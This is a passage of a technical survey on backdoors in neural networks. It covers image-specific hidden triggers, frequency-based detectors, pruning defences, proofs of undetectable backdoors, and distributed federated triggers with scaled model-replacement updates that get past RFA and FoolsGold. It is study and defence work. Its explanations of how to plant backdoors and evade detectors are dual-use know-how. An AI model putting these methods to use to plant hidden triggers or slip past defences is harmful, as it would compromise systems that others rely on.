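The pattern differs between images because the encoder adapts its changes to the existing pixels. Suppose an encoder wrote a 1 by making the left of two neighbouring pixels at least 2 levels brighter than the right. It could change a pair with the values 100 and 103 to 103 and 101, and leave a pair with 100 and 98 as it is. Both pairs would then carry the same message, but copying the second pair's (zero) change to the first would not write it. A trained encoder follows a far more complicated rule that covers the whole image.

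The standard tests look for a trigger that works on any image. If every image needs its own pattern, there may be no single patch for Neural Cleanse to find, and a pattern fitted to one image may stop working when STRIP blends that image with others. SentiNet, which also tests inputs, finds the regions of an image that drive the model's answer and checks whether any of them has the same effect in other images. Yuezun Li and colleagues add that fine-pruning may work only because a simple trigger shared by all images is encoded in a few separate neurons.

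### Success rates and a test with swapped triggers

Yuezun Li and colleagues tested their attack on 200 classes of ImageNet, with 500 training images each, and on photographs of 100 celebrities, with 380 images each for training and testing. They poisoned 10% of the training images and compared their attack with BadNets and with a blended attack, which overlays a square at 10% opacity.

| Attack | Success rate, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Success rate, faces | Clean accuracy, faces | PSNR, ImageNet |
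|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.0% | 85.8% | 0.1% | 97.3% | – |
| BadNets | 99.7% | 85.9% | 100% | 96.0% | 25.6 |
| Blended square | 95.8% | 85.1% | 99.1% | 95.7% | 45.8 |
| Image-specific pattern | 99.5% | 85.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 27.2 |

The success rate stayed above 95% with only 2% of the images poisoned. An attacker can also reuse an encoder on another dataset, as one trained on faces reached a 99.4% success rate on ImageNet. Even random noise activated the backdoor almost every time once the encoder had written the string into it.

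These patterns change the image much more than text hidden in the lowest bits does. A PSNR of 27.2 corresponds to a mean squared change of about 124 (roughly 11 levels per colour value), compared with 0.5 for a message that fills only the lowest bits. The evidence that the patterns are invisible consists of example images that look natural, without a volunteer test like the one in *Poison Ink*. PSNR is also an unreliable guide to visibility, since the blended square has a far better score but remains visible against dark backgrounds.

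Yuezun Li and colleagues also tested whether a pattern computed for one image works on another. On ImageNet, swapping the patterns reduced the success rate from 99.5% to 23.3%. On faces, it fell only to 98.1%. They suggest that the patterns carry over because faces closely resemble each other. The face triggers looked different but were largely interchangeable, so the attack did not fully break the assumption of a common trigger for faces.

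In the main experiments, the image-specific attack had a lower Neural Cleanse anomaly index and a higher STRIP entropy than the other two attacks. SentiNet's maps did not locate its trigger. Spectral Signatures, which detects outliers among the features of training images, gave unexpectedly high scores to clean images. Pruning 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer reduced the blended attack's success rate to below 10%, while the image-specific attack's rate stayed above 95%.

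The pruning result is weaker than it looks, because the description of the test mentions no further training after pruning, and Liu and colleagues had already shown that pruning alone can fail. Neural Cleanse also did better on faces with a different network, VGG-16, where the image-specific attack had the highest anomaly index of the three. Yuezun Li and colleagues still count this as resistance because the reconstructed pattern was meaningless. But the index alone can justify rejecting a model, and the search should be able to detect interchangeable triggers.

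### Traces in the high frequencies

A test that examines each image separately does not need a common trigger. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, built one that treats an image as a sum of waves. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, converts pixel values into the strengths of these waves, from slow changes of brightness across the picture to rapid ones from pixel to pixel. For a row of $N$ pixels with the values $g_0$ to $g_{N-1}$, the strength at frequency $k$ is

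$$D_k = w_k \sum_{x=0}^{N-1} g_x \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(x+\frac{1}{2}\right)k\right]$$

The scale factor $w_k$ is $\sqrt{1/N}$ for $k=0$ and $\sqrt{2/N}$ for all other frequencies.

A smooth row of four pixels with the values 100, 102, 104 and 106 gives the strengths 206, −4.5, 0 and −0.3. The first two, which represent the average brightness and the slow slope, account for almost everything. A trigger that alternately adds and subtracts 2 changes the row to 102, 100, 106 and 104, with the strengths 206, −2.9, 0 and 3.4. A person would hardly notice a change of two levels, but the size of the fastest wave has grown more than tenfold.

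In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the strength of each frequency component falls steeply, roughly as the inverse square of its frequency. Zeng and colleagues found that all the triggers they examined disturb this pattern. A patch has sharp edges, noise varies from pixel to pixel, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Triggers made by image generators show traces of the steps that enlarge a small picture.

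Zeng and colleagues' detector is a network trained on the spectra of clean images and of the same images with random blocks, noise, shadows or faint overlays. Its training data contains no real triggers. The table shows the share of triggered images it detected. The false-alarm rates are calculated from its reported accuracies on test sets in which half the images were clean.

| Images | BadNets patch | Blended picture | $L_2$ noise | $L_0$ noise | False alarms |
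|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 96.3% | 99.99% | 100% | 2.3% |
| German traffic signs | 92.6% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 12.1% |
| Faces | 96.9% | 100% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Shaofeng Li and colleagues designed the noise triggers to escape the human eye, so a pattern that people can't see can be the easiest kind for this detector to catch. Its average detection rate across all triggers and datasets was 98.5%. A comparable detector that received pixels instead of frequencies had detection rates between 0% and 72% on CIFAR-10.

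False alarms limit the detector's use. If 10 of 1,000 incoming traffic signs carried a trigger, it would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 120 clean signs. The detector also needs training images similar to those it will check. When trained on CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 63% of clean traffic signs. Further training based on 100 clean signs reduced this to 17%, but the share of blended triggers it caught dropped from 96.2% to 45.7%.

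Zeng and colleagues did not test the patterns from Yuezun Li's group. A U-Net, a type of network that also enlarges small feature maps, generates those patterns, so they may leave similar traces, but this is conjecture.

### Triggers without high-frequency traces

An attacker who expects this test can design a smooth trigger. Filtering the rapid changes out of existing patterns works poorly. When Zeng and colleagues tried it, the average success rate was 75.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%. They did better by searching for a new pattern and filtering it at every step of the search. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, this trigger succeeded on 97.3% of images, with a clean accuracy of 84.5%.

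The detector can learn to recognise smooth triggers. After further training on images with the new trigger, it was 82.5% accurate on that trigger and caught 89.4% of images with filtered patterns it had not seen. Training on a simple filtered pattern did not help against other patterns. A defender therefore has to train the detector on a strong smooth trigger, and the retrained detector still misses more than the original did with ordinary triggers.

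Later attacks write the trigger directly into selected frequencies. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) chooses frequencies to which the model is sensitive, and also proposes two defences that alter each input's spectrum. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) keeps the change at each chosen frequency small enough that people do not notice it. Neither choosing sensitive frequencies nor keeping the changes small is enough alone to guarantee that the spectrum looks ordinary.

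*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) addresses this gap. It notes that carelessly chosen frequency triggers leave recognisable marks in the spectrum, and adds a penalty meant to hide the trigger in both the picture and its frequencies. One penalty is enough because the squared changes add up to the same total in both. In the row of four pixels, that total is 16 for both the pixels and the waves.

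### Neurons that respond to the trigger

However faint the trigger, the model has to respond to it strongly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, looked for signs of this in the model itself, using 12 existing attacks and 17 defences. They measured how much each neuron reacts to the trigger, a quantity called trigger-activated change (TAC):

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \big\| f_k(x) - f_k(x') \big\|_2$$

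Here $f_k$ is the output of neuron $k$, $x'$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, and the average covers $n$ clean images. In a convolutional network, each "neuron" is a channel that outputs a map of numbers. Xu and colleagues examined a layer of 512 neurons in backdoored models and found that some had far higher values than the rest. For each of ten attacks, they found a threshold such that switching off the neurons above it disabled the backdoor and kept accuracy on clean images high.

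Calculating TAC requires the trigger, so it explains a weakness but does not give the defender a test. Practical defences have to find the same neurons indirectly. ANP disturbs the weights to see which neurons activate a backdoor, then removes those. CLP needs no data and removes neurons whose weights could amplify small input changes unusually strongly. FT-SAM retrains the model in a way that reduces unusually large weights. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

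| Trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 2.8% |
| Blended picture (visible) | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 99.9% | 18.9% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Input-aware (different for each image) | 97.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
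| Narcissus (correct labels) | 99.6% | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 24.0% |

Three invisible triggers in the table, WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware one, were mostly easier to remove than the visible ones. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs more prominent internal features to react to a smaller change in the image.

The input-aware attack is the most similar to Yuezun Li's in this comparison because it also gives each image its own trigger, although its attacker must control the training. Fine-pruning reduced its success rate to 1.2%, so a different trigger for each image is not enough to protect a backdoor from pruning, contrary to what the argument about simple common triggers suggested. Xu and colleagues did not test Yuezun Li's attack, which might resist pruning better.

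The defences were less dependable on larger images. On 200 classes of ImageNet, WaNet still had a success rate of 99.8% after CLP, and the input-aware attack 84.5%. FT-SAM reduced both to below 1%, but Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose triggers imitate features of the target class, still had success rates of 83.4% and 98.9% against it. AdvDoor's success rate was at least 61% against all three defences that Xu and colleagues tried on these images. Their finding that every attack fails against at least one defence of this kind applies to CIFAR-10.

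Repair can also damage the model. FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy on traffic signs from 99.1% to 92.7% in the model with the input-aware backdoor, about eight times as many errors. Accuracy on individual classes may fall even when the average does not. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* when they repaired an input-aware backdoor in a CIFAR-100 model with D3, a method that pushes the weights away from their backdoored starting point. The attack's success rate fell to 0.05% and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points, but in each of three runs the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 equally large classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which gains in other classes can offset.

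### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that hiding a backdoor in one place tends to leave it exposed in another. The researchers measured the traces of ten attacks in the images, in the model's features and in its weights, and a different attack left the smallest traces in each. BppAttack left the smallest in the images. Adap-Patch, which makes the features of triggered and clean images overlap, left the smallest in the features, and an attack designed to spread the backdoor over many neurons left the smallest in the weights.

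Across 76 backdoored models, the sizes of the traces in the images and in the weights had an average rank correlation of −0.28, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. Attacks with fainter triggers tended to leave larger traces in the weights, but the link is weak. Small traces can also mean that the attack failed. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, BppAttack left hardly any trace in a model for larger photographs, but its success rate was 1%.

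Their measurements also show that a defender without the trigger may see little sign of a backdoor. CLP scores each neuron by an upper bound on how much it can amplify a change. On CIFAR-10, the highest bound was 6.1 in a clean model, 6.3 in a model with a WaNet backdoor and 9.4 in one with BppAttack. On CIFAR-100, it was lower in a BadNets model (4.6) than in the clean model (4.9). A defender using only this value could detect BppAttack but not WaNet or BadNets.

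*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test of defences, with more than 3,000 experiments on 15 defences and five attacks. On CIFAR-100, two defences, NAD and PDB, reduced the success rate of simple triggers to 1% or less and kept accuracy on clean images between 60% and 70%. NAD retrains the model to imitate a copy fine-tuned on clean data. During training, PDB plants a harmless backdoor that overrides the attacker's.

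On the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, NAD ruined the model's accuracy and PDB did not finish within ten hours. Only Metasift, which cleans the training data before training starts, worked. It held the success rate of BadNets, blended and WaNet triggers to at most 0.7%, with a clean accuracy of about 71%. On CIFAR-100, however, models trained with Metasift had a clean accuracy of only about 12%.

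Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might improve these results. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to tune them. Most published evaluations would not reveal such failures. Of the 183 defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed, about 73% were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Only nine of the papers reported how well hidden their attacks were. Neither this comparison nor the one by Tajalli and colleagues includes the attack from Yuezun Li's group.

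### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Each of these tests misses some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for certain models, no practical test can find all backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their definition compares two ways of producing a classifier that answers +1 or −1. Honest training returns a classifier $h$. The attacker's procedure returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ for which

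$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ noticeably better than chance. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that has an outside company train a model for loan decisions. The company could later sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, such as a change to the last digits of the requested amount.

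If the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers, an attacker can hide such a backdoor in any classifier. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a check that reverses the answer if a few inconspicuous digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The signature depends on the rest of the input, so this trigger also changes each time, and someone who has seen triggered applications still can't make a new one. The guarantee does not hold if the bank examines the model's internals.

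The other main result does cover full access to the weights and the training data, but only for special models. One is the random Fourier features model, a network with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. The attacker tampers only with the random draw and otherwise follows the training method exactly, using the correct data.

Each hidden unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. In the tampered draw, all units share a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every feature and so reverses the answer. To anyone who doesn't know the direction, the weights look like an ordinary random draw. Telling the two apart would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that is hard if certain problems about lattices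 (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. A similar proof for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the search in random data for a faint direction that involves only a few of the variables.

Nobody has proved these assumptions, though much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones.

### What the theorem leaves open for trained networks

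Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under these assumptions is too broad for defenders who have the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives an exact description of a clean model. In ordinary networks, no known formula describes the distribution of the trained weights, and a signal has to pass through many interdependent layers.

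The theorem also does not show that poisoned data produce undetectable backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such attacks to fall short of being undetectable, because methods like Spectral Signatures can find traces of them. Yuezun Li's group uses poisoned data to train the model to respond to image-specific triggers, so the attack's success against a handful of tests is an experimental result, without a proof that it is undetectable.

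Researchers have since tried to extend the guarantee. A 2024 result covers neural networks and language models even when the defender has full access, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of making programs unreadable that is still far too slow to be practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern networks, and defences based on the weights failed in its experiments. Its formal proof applies only to an idealised setting, and a proof for trained networks would probably require the missing description of their weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a stronger kind of guarantee, that no algorithm can detect the backdoor, however long it runs.

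### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways to do this in 2022. First, the company training the model could prove that it trained the model correctly, but it would also have to prove that it drew the random numbers honestly, and this helps only users who already know how to train the model. Second, the user could train the model a little further, but backdoors based on signatures can survive that. Third, the user could add random noise to every input, but this works only if the user knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows the noise can design a trigger to withstand it.

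Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that users can sometimes weaken or remove even undetectable backdoors. Their approach draws on random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets one compute the answer for a particular input from the answers for random inputs.

Suppose the correct answer is the last digit of $3x$, for $x$ from 0 to 9. A backdoored model answers correctly except at 4, where it gives 9 instead of 2. To get the answer for 4 without asking for it directly, the user draws a random number, say 5, and asks the model about 4 + 5 = 9 and about 5. The answers are 7 and 5, and their difference is 2, which is correct. The attacker can choose the input 4 but not the random number, so they cannot steer the questions towards the backdoor. With a larger range of numbers and a model that is wrong for 1% of them, this procedure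 would fail at most 2% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer would make errors even rarer.

The method needs only the model's answers, not its weights. But it works only if the correct labels follow a suitable rule, whatever model the attacker supplies. Multiplication follows such a rule, because the answer for a sum is the sum of the answers. No known rule of this kind determines whether a photograph shows a stop sign from the labels of randomly altered photographs.

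## One trigger divided among several federated participants

In federated learning, only the participants see their training data, so a malicious participant doesn't need to hide the trigger from people. The attacker must instead overcome the averaging, which dilutes every update, and any checks the server runs on the updates it receives. *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack), by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), proposed to do both by dividing one trigger among several malicious participants. Earlier attacks on federated learning had given every malicious participant the complete trigger.

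### Four pieces of one trigger

In the image experiments, the full trigger consists of four short white bars near the top left corner, two above and two below, with small gaps between them. Each of four malicious participants gets one bar as its trigger piece. It poisons some of its local images with this bar, trains as usual and returns the result to the server. Once the shared model includes all four contributions, the attacker puts all four bars on an image, a combination that no participant trained on.

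Xie and colleagues assume that the attackers control their own data and local training completely, but can change neither the server's way of combining updates nor anything the honest participants do. Attacker $i$ looks for the local weights

$$w_i^{*} = \arg\max_{w_i}\left(\sum_{j\in S^i_{\text{poi}}} P\big[G^{t+1}(R(x^i_j,\phi^{*}_i))=\tau;\,\gamma;\,I\big] + \sum_{j\in S^i_{\text{cln}}} P\big[G^{t+1}(x^i_j)=y^i_j\big]\right)$$

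The function $R$ adds a trigger to image $x^i_j$, and $\phi_i^{*}$ describes attacker $i$'s piece of the trigger. The first sum covers the poisoned samples, $S^i_{\text{poi}}$, and grows as the next shared model, $G^{t+1}$, becomes more likely to assign them to the target class $\tau$. The second sum covers the clean samples, $S^i_{\text{cln}}$, and grows as the model becomes more likely to give them their correct labels $y^i_j$. The attacker enlarges its update by a factor of $\gamma$, and $I$ is the number of rounds between attacks.

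A participant cannot compute the next shared model because it depends on updates that others are still preparing. Each attacker instead trains its local model with an ordinary classification loss on batches that mix poisoned and clean samples.

The full trigger appears nowhere in this objective, but it can still work if the effects of its pieces add up. Suppose the model's score for the digit 4 is 6 points above its score for the target class, the digit 2, and each bar adds 2 points to the target's score. One bar cuts the lead to 4 points, and the model still answers 4. Four bars add 8 points, and the model answers 2. In real networks, the effects do not add so neatly.

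Xie and colleagues illustrate this with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's classification. Adding any single bar to a handwritten 4 left the classification unchanged, and Grad-CAM highlighted nothing in the corner with the bar. With all four bars, the model classified the digit as a 2, and the highlighted area moved to the trigger. They take this as evidence that the pieces are stealthy. But a few example digits cannot show how often a single piece works, and on one of their datasets the success rate of the pieces kept rising for as long as the attackers kept poisoning.

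### Poisoning in every round

Xie and colleagues use two attack schedules from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). In the first, the attackers send poisoned updates in every round, without enlarging them. The server combines ten updates per round, one from each attacker and the rest from randomly chosen honest participants.

This removes chance from the comparison, but it favours the attackers. If the server picked ten of the 100 participants in the image experiments at random, it would include all four attackers about once in 18,700 rounds and none of them in about 65% of rounds. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) calls a fixed number of attackers per round unrealistic, since the server cannot tell who is malicious. In that paper's experiments with random selection, DBA failed on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small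 photographs in 200 classes, even without a defence.

Studies still differ on how often an attacker takes part in training. In *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for federated backdoors, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) list papers in which an attacker takes part once, at fixed intervals or in every round. They chose random selection for most of their own experiments because they consider it the most practical.

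### One enlarged update

The second schedule needs only one update from each attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the underlying method model replacement. It exploits the server's rule for computing the next shared model,

$$G^{t+1} = G^{t} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^{t}\big)$$

where $G^t$ is the current shared model, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that participant $i$ returns, $n$ is the number of updates in the round and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. With $\eta=1$ this is federated averaging with equal weights. A smaller $\eta$ makes the shared model change more slowly.

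Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants it to become the next shared model. Late in training, the honest participants' changes point in different directions and largely cancel out, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero. Solving the rule for the attacker's own contribution gives

$$\tilde{L}^{t+1} = \gamma\,(X-G^{t}) + G^{t}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

The attacker multiplies the difference between the backdoored model and the current one by $\gamma$, and averaging shrinks this difference back to its original size.

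For their one-off attacks, Xie and colleagues set the server's learning rate to 0.1, with ten participants per round. The server therefore adds one hundredth (0.1/10) of each update to the shared model, and an attacker who enlarges a malicious update 100 times gets it added at its original size. If a weight stands at 0.50 and the attacker wants 0.60, the attacker returns 0.50 + 100 × 0.10 = 10.50. Even if all nine honest participants raised the weight by 0.05, they would together add only 0.0045, and the result would be 0.6045.

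The paper prints the factor inverted, as $\eta/N$, which would be 0.01 in this example and would make the malicious update even smaller. But the factors used in the experiments (100 for images, 30 for loan data in most tests) enlarged the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use $n$ for all participants, including those not selected in a round. With 100 participants and a server rate of 1, they also get a factor of 100.

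In the CIFAR-10 experiments of "How To Backdoor Federated Learning", the trigger was a feature that some photographs already contained, such as racing stripes on a car, and the target class was "bird". After one participant submitted a single enlarged update, a method called model replacement, the model classified nearly all test images with the feature as birds. A single poisoned update of normal size had no such effect. When attackers could take part repeatedly, those controlling 1% of the participants did as well with model replacement as those controlling 20% did with poisoned data alone.

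A backdoor planted early in training soon disappears because the honest participants are still learning the same common patterns, and their combined update overwrites it. Once the model has nearly converged, their updates mostly cancel out and no longer overwrite the backdoor. Another reason Xie and colleagues waited was that their image models hardly learned the normal task when poisoned from the first round.

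On MNIST, the four attackers each send one enlarged update, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18 respectively. The single attacker used for comparison sends one enlarged update with the full trigger in round 18. Both attacks therefore end in the same round, and the experiment measures how quickly later honest updates erase the backdoors.

This schedule depends less on luck than the first. If each round selected ten of 100 participants at random, it would take about 20 rounds on average for all four attackers to be selected at least once, although they could not choose the order or spacing of their selections.

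### Four datasets

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on three image datasets and about 2.26 million loan records from Lending Club. They gave the participants unequal mixtures of the image classes and divided the loans by US state.

| Dataset | Classes | Participants | Attackers and their pieces | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 9 | 51 | 3, with two features each | fully paid, but outside the credit policy |
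| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 4, with a bar of 1 × 4 pixels each | digit 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100 | 4, with a bar of 1 × 6 pixels each | bird |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100 | 4, with a bar of 2 × 10 pixels each | bullfrog |

Loan records have no pixels, so the trigger consists of six features that normally matter little to the prediction, such as the number of bankruptcies on public record. Each attacker sets two of these features to values slightly above the highest in the data.

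With repeated poisoning, the divided trigger succeeded more often than the single attacker's trigger on all four datasets. On MNIST it also took effect sooner. The full trigger succeeded more often than any of its pieces, and on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet its success rate rose without a matching rise for the pieces. Triggers of other shapes gave the same ranking. In one test the four attackers each used a letter of "ICLR", and in another each used a quarter of a pair of glasses.

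When the attackers enlarged their updates, both attacks reached a high success rate at first but differed afterwards. Fifty rounds after the attack on MNIST, the divided trigger still succeeded on 89% of triggered images, compared with 21% for the single attacker's trigger. The full trigger also remained effective longer than its individual pieces. On CIFAR-10, the single attacker's success rate fell immediately after the attack and then slowly recovered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen the same pattern and attributed it to the attacker's low learning rate, which produces a backdoored model very close to the current one. In their explanation, the honest participants' larger steps carry the shared model past this backdoored model, but later training often leads back to a model with the backdoor.

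In the loan experiment, backdoor training made the model rely more on the trigger features. Xie and colleagues approximated the network with a decision tree and ranked all 91 features by their influence in it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the six trigger features scored between 1 and 8 in the clean model and between 28 and 82 in the backdoored one. A defender with a trusted earlier version of the model could look for such a jump, though other changes in the data might also cause one.

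### Replacing the average with a geometric median

A server can make it harder for a few participants to move the model by changing how it combines updates. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, proposed a rule known as RFA, which uses the geometric median instead of the average. This is the point $z$ with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the participants' models $w_k$:

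$$\min_z \sum_{k} \alpha_k\,\|z-w_k\|$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is participant $k$'s share of the data. For a single number and equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If five participants return 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 10.50 for one model parameter, the average is 2.51 but the median is 0.55, and it would stay at 0.55 even if the last participant returned a million.

The server finds the point by repeated averaging. It starts with a guess, divides each participant's weight by the distance between that participant's model and the guess, computes a new average with these weights, and repeats. Models farther from the guess count less in the average, but none are removed. In the experiments of Pillutla and colleagues, three to five repetitions gave a good approximation. Because the server needs only averages, a cryptographic protocol can hide the individual updates from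 it.

The method tolerates corrupted updates as long as they hold less than half of the total weight, but its guarantee weakens well before that limit. If they hold a share $\theta$, the exact geometric median $\hat z$ satisfies

$$\|\hat z - z\| \le \frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}\,\max_{k\ \text{honest}}\|w_k-z\|$$

for any reference point $z$, such as the ideal model. If all participants have equal weight, one attacker among ten can move the result at most 2.25 times as far from that point as the farthest honest model. Four attackers among ten can move it up to 6 times as far. A comparison between one attacker and four therefore also compares two levels of protection.

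Xie and colleagues tested RFA only with repeated poisoning, because enlarged updates are easier to detect. On Tiny ImageNet, the single attacker failed for at least 80 rounds while the divided trigger succeeded. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the divided trigger had a much higher success rate and took effect much faster. On the loan data, the single attacker eventually succeeded too, but needed over 20 more rounds.

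They attribute the result to distance from the geometric median. The four attackers' updates lay closer to it than the single attacker's, so RFA gave them more weight. The table shows these distances and the weights from FoolsGold, the second defence they tested.

| Dataset | Distance from the median under RFA: divided trigger | Distance: single attacker | Summed FoolsGold weights: divided trigger | FoolsGold weight: single attacker |
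|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 1.03 to 1.48 | 2.57 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 148 to 175 | 196 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43 to 397 | 431 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

Some of the differences between the average distances are small compared with the variation around them. On the loan data, the averages differ by at most 0.10, with standard deviations of about 0.5. A smaller distance also doesn't show that a piece of the trigger is less conspicuous than the full trigger. Four attackers with the same target class pull the median towards themselves more than a single attacker can, which shortens their distance from it.

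### Reducing the weight of similar updates

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence against an attacker who joins under many false identities, called sybils. Sybils pursue the same goal, so their updates are more alike than those of honest participants, who have different data. The server therefore reduces the weight of participants whose updates are too similar.

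It works as follows:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far. Updates from a single round vary too much to compare.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between these totals for every pair of participants. The measure ignores the size of the updates, which an attacker could easily change.
3. It gives each participant a score of 1 minus the highest similarity to anyone else, and divides all scores by the largest one. A correction protects honest participants who happen to resemble an attacker.
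4. It pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 with the formula below, and multiplies each update by the result.

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right)$$

The server sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Fung and colleagues used $\kappa=1$. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.9 and no honest participant has a similarity above 0.2 to anyone, so that the best honest score is 0.8. The sybils score 0.1, which becomes 0.125 after the division. The formula turns this into −1.45, so their weight is 0. But the formula gives full weight to any score above about 0.62, so it doesn't penalize attackers whose updates are only moderately similar.

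FoolsGold kept the attack's success rate below 1% on handwritten digits and faces when five sybils relabelled one class as another, whether or not the honest participants' data overlapped. It did worst against a single attacker. Fung and colleagues explain that it cannot tell a lone malicious participant from an honest one, and recommend combining it with a defence against small numbers of attackers.

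Xie and colleagues report their largest gap between the divided trigger and the single attacker's trigger in their test of FoolsGold on MNIST. In round 30, twenty rounds after the poisoning began, the success rates were 91.55% for the divided trigger and 2.91% for the single attacker's. The divided trigger was also notably more successful and faster on the other two image datasets. On the loan data, FoolsGold gave attackers high weights and the backdoor took hold quickly.

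According to Xie and colleagues, FoolsGold reduces the weight of the individual DBA attackers because they share a target class, but their combined weight can still exceed the single attacker's. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this account. Three of the four DBA attackers had weights of 0.26 to 0.37, yet the four together had more than twice the single attacker's weight.

On MNIST, however, FoolsGold filtered out none of the attackers. The four attackers and the single attacker all kept a weight of at least 0.99, so filtering cannot explain why the single attacker reached only 2.91%. In effect, the comparison was between four poisoned updates per round and one.

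Dividing the trigger may still have helped the attackers in this test. Four participants who all train on the full trigger would probably send more similar updates than four who train on different bars, so FoolsGold might have caught them. Xie and colleagues would have needed to run four attackers with the full trigger against the same defence to find out.

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, DBA got past both RFA and FoolsGold more easily when the honest participants' images differed more from one participant to the next. The honest updates then differed more too, so the malicious ones stood out less. With ordinary averaging, the distribution of the data made little difference. Xie and colleagues also tested DBA against Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which discard suspicious updates outright, and it succeeded on some datasets and failed on others.

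### Position, spacing and size of the pieces

Xie and colleagues varied one factor at a time to find out what the attack depends on, mostly using the schedule in which each attacker sends a single enlarged update.

The trigger's position mattered most on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. A trigger near a corner lasted longer than one in the middle, where the main object usually is, because honest participants constantly retrain the model on those central pixels and so overwrite the backdoor. For MNIST, the paper reports 91.57% for the top left corner and 1.45% for the centre, both measured 40 rounds after the attack. It calls these figures accuracy on the normal task, but they are probably attack success rates, since a model that guessed digits at random would score about 10% on the normal task.

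In the loan data, the most important features correspond to the centre of the image. After 20 rounds, the success rate of a trigger made of these features had dropped to 0%, while a trigger made of unimportant features still succeeded 85.72% of the time.

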